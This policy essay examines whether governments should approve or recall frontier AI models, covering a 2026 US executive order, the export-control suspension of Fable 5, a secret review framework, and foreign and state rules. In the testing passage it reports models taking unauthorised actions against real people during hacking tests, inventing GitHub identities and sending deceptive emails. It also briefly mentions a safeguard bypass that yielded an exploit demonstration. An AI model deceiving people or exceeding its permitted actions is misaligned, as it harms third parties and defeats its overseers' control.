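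*Frontier AI Regulation* gives three reasons why companies' own rules would not be enough. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and copies spread quickly. The paper proposes that governments first sponsor safety standards, then require companies to register and report what they are building, and finally enforce the standards. Enforcement could mean fines or requiring a licence to release a model, and perhaps even to train one. The paper argues that licences are justified only for the riskiest work.

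### Would drug-style approval fit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell explained in their 2024 paper why the FDA's veto makes drug companies test more, but they doubted that a veto would do the same for AI. Their reasons amount to five conditions that drugs mostly meet and that AI now meets to varying degrees.

A regulator has to be able to define the product it approves. A drug tablet is the same in every pharmacy, but a hosted model changes whenever the company adjusts its weights or filters, as when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards, so approving the model alone would not be enough. Approval would have to cover a particular combination of weights, safeguards and permitted users, and include a rule for updates. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical software get a plan for future changes approved in advance, and this might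 also work for small chatbot updates.

The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. This is easy for hosted models, because only a few companies can afford to train the best ones. It becomes nearly impossible after an open-weight release, because anyone can then retrain the model and pass it on.

A government gate needs tests that measure the risk. Tests of a model's hacking ability have become fairly good, and government testers can now compare models on the same simulated network. Tests of a model's own conduct are much worse, and they failed to predict the break-ins of summer 2026. Carpenter and Ezell were also concerned about harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and about harms that spread to people who never used the product. A drug trial measures what happens to the patients in it, and no equivalent trial exists for an epidemic.

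The regulator has to be able to see testing. The FDA knows about human trials because companies must ask before starting them. An AI company can train a model, test it and use it on its own servers without telling anyone outside the company.

Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce a ban. The American government can have an American company's hosted model switched off within hours, as it showed in June 2026, but it can't stop people from downloading a model published by a company in Beijing.

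A gate would therefore fit best if it covered hosted models from a few American companies and judged them on their hacking ability. The United States got roughly this kind of gate in the summer of 2026, but Congress did not create it.

### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Under the order, officials design classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

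Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That first outside release may come well before the public one. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

The president probably had little choice but to make the scheme voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that he could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if big developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the review was too short to find the risks. Thirty days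 is less than the two months testers took to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

### Fable 5 disappears

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

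The Commerce Department has long been able to require a licence for a particular sale by sending an individual company a private "is-informed" letter. It has used such letters fairly often to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the directive's breadth unprecedented.

The legal basis was also questionable. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer never receives the software or its source code. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

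The US government issued the directive to suspend access to Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

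Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models it asked to write the exploit demonstration could do so, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the marginal risk from the bypass was close to zero, and the government had withdrawn a filtered model while equally able ones stayed available. The evidence comes from the company that wanted its product back, but the government has not published anything to contradict it.

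On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

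OpenAI had its own model, GPT-5.6, ready that month. At the government's request, the company first released it on 26 June as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and objected to making it the long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users who need them. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

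Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no order was needed, because the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI has not said this is why it waited, and it may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but refusing would have been unwise just after Anthropic lost its best product in an evening.

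### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who were briefed.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks." During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access applies to companies' internal use of new models, which many earlier proposals overlooked.

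Officials also asked companies to submit models as close as possible to launch. Testing this late makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but the government sees the model too late to prevent accidents during the company's own testing, such as that summer's break-ins.

Government testing can go wrong in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute admitted that during its hacking tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models invented identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). An agency that tests dangerous models needs containment as good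 as the developer's.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. An official had already acknowledged to Axios that the framework was unclassified, adding "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two sides reached an agreement over the records in September, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

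The withheld records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access. The government cited the exemption for classified information, among other grounds, which is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. It also withheld the document it cites as covering the framework's legal authority. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its account is based on the government's own index, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep it secret.

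### Recall without rules

The June episode was the first time a government had forced a widely used frontier model off the market, and technically it went smoothly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers in one evening, whereas the FDA needed nearly its whole field force to find the elixir in 1937. This supports the argument that a developer can release a hosted model earlier because it can be withdrawn.

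It also shows that officials may recall sound models, a risk the argument leaves out. In the two-period example, with its invented numbers, releasing at once with a perfect recall was worth 12. If regulators also wrongly withdraw a third of the sound models after the first period, the second period is worth 6 instead of 9, and the total drops to 9, no better than waiting for a perfect test. Fable 5 was gone for less than three weeks, so the actual loss was smaller. But the security teams using Mythos 5 to repair software, whom the government most wanted to have it, also lost access for at least two weeks.

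Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use them. But the department had no way to judge how serious a particular bypass is, and Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed measure either. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first of these.

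Anthropic also had no obvious way to contest the decision before it took effect. The FDA gives reasons when it refuses a drug, and a manufacturer could challenge the agency's ephedra ban in court. The only known lawsuit over the Anthropic decision came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). No court has ruled on whether the department may impose such a ban again, and 18 days is usually too short for a court to do so.

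Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials are being fair. Just Security reported speculation that they had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The complaint came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own models. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, and responsible researchers should report flaws. But if a competitor's private warning can get a product removed, the government needs to publish rules about what evidence counts.

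Large developers have an advantage under the framework because they have read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A smaller company can't prepare a model for tests it has never seen. Semafor reported concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

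The effect on open-weight developers is less clear. They escape the review, which might help them catch up, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The review also omits the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those anyway.

### Whether Congress should build a gate

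Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, disliked the framework as much as people who want regulation did. He called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. Saif Khan, who advised that administration on technology, described the approvals as an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks and therefore hiring nobody with the expertise to judge them.

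Writers at the libertarian Cato Institute have long objected to FDA-style approval because it delays useful products, and they see no reason to copy it for AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a lighter approach. Companies would agree to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, access to models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, and officials would respond to any threat through existing channels. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that favours this plan, points out that it needs no new law. It warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

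That warning looks well founded after June 2026. But Congress had not created a choke point; the administration found one in an export law written for other purposes. Ball and Frazier's plan would not obviously have prevented this, because one part of the government had worked with Anthropic for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and another part still withdrew the model three days after release.

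Supporters of a statutory gate want to replace this improvised power with a limited one. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to attach conditions to any such order, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Without published rules, he notes, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to the best models and deny it to the other. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts. It expressed this support on the day the government shut down its models, which makes the support more credible, though a large company can also afford compliance costs that would hurt a small rival.

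Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led body. She argues that the national security agencies are the wrong place for it because outsiders can't see or question their decisions. However, the NSA has expertise in hacking, and some tests have to stay secret or developers could train their models to pass them. The rules can still be public, just as universities publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

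A statute could still go wrong, because the agency would have the same incentives as the FDA: the public would blame it for a harmful model but seldom for a delayed one. The statute would also have to define a covered model, which the administration has not clearly done even in private. The case for a law is strongest for emergency recalls, because the government has already shown that it will order them. The case for routine approval of every frontier model depends much more on whether the tests can measure the danger.

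### Europe, China and the states

The European Union's AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

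The EU therefore has a legal power to recall models and procedures for using it, which the United States lacked in June. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones. Those duties are sensible when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model, but the power to withdraw it will be of little use afterwards. The threshold is also crude, because developers can make a smaller model more capable with better methods or by training it on a stronger model's answers. The Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold too.

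China comes much closer to having a gate before launch. Since August 2023, companies offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. Officials examine the service, and the company can't simply launch while it waits. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a set of ordinary ones.

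The Chinese authorities had registered 346 services by March 2025, so pre-launch review need not stop an industry from growing. But the review is mainly about political content. The standard's first category of forbidden output is material that violates "core socialist values", and passing is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone break into a bank. The rules apply to services for the Chinese public, so they are not designed to stop a company from publishing model weights for the rest of the world. Moonshot and Z.ai could comply with them and still release models with the hacking skills that worried British and American testers.

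California and New York rely on disclosure. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million each. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

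New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and removed the ban. The final version gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027.

Disclosure laws cost little and let states enforce promises that companies made voluntarily, but the company still decides whether to release a model. Under California's law, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone in April 2026 as long as it published its report and followed its own framework, which did not require it to hold the model back.

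### A gate that loosens with experience

Utah has tried approving a single use of AI instead of a model. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

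This pilot meets Carpenter and Ezell's conditions far better than a gate for general-purpose models could. The product is narrow, the state knows who runs it, a doctor can judge whether a prescription was right, and the state can end the pilot. Starting with acne also follows Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to allow the least dangerous uses first.

The number of prescriptions physicians review limits what the state can learn. If they find no serious mistakes in the first 100, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 without one, it could still be about 0.6 percent. That is probably good enough for acne cream, where most mistakes do little harm, but would be alarming for a drug that can stop the heart.

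Counting users works less well when the danger comes from the user. If one customer in a million wants to use a model to attack a hospital, the first 500 customers will almost certainly not include such a person.
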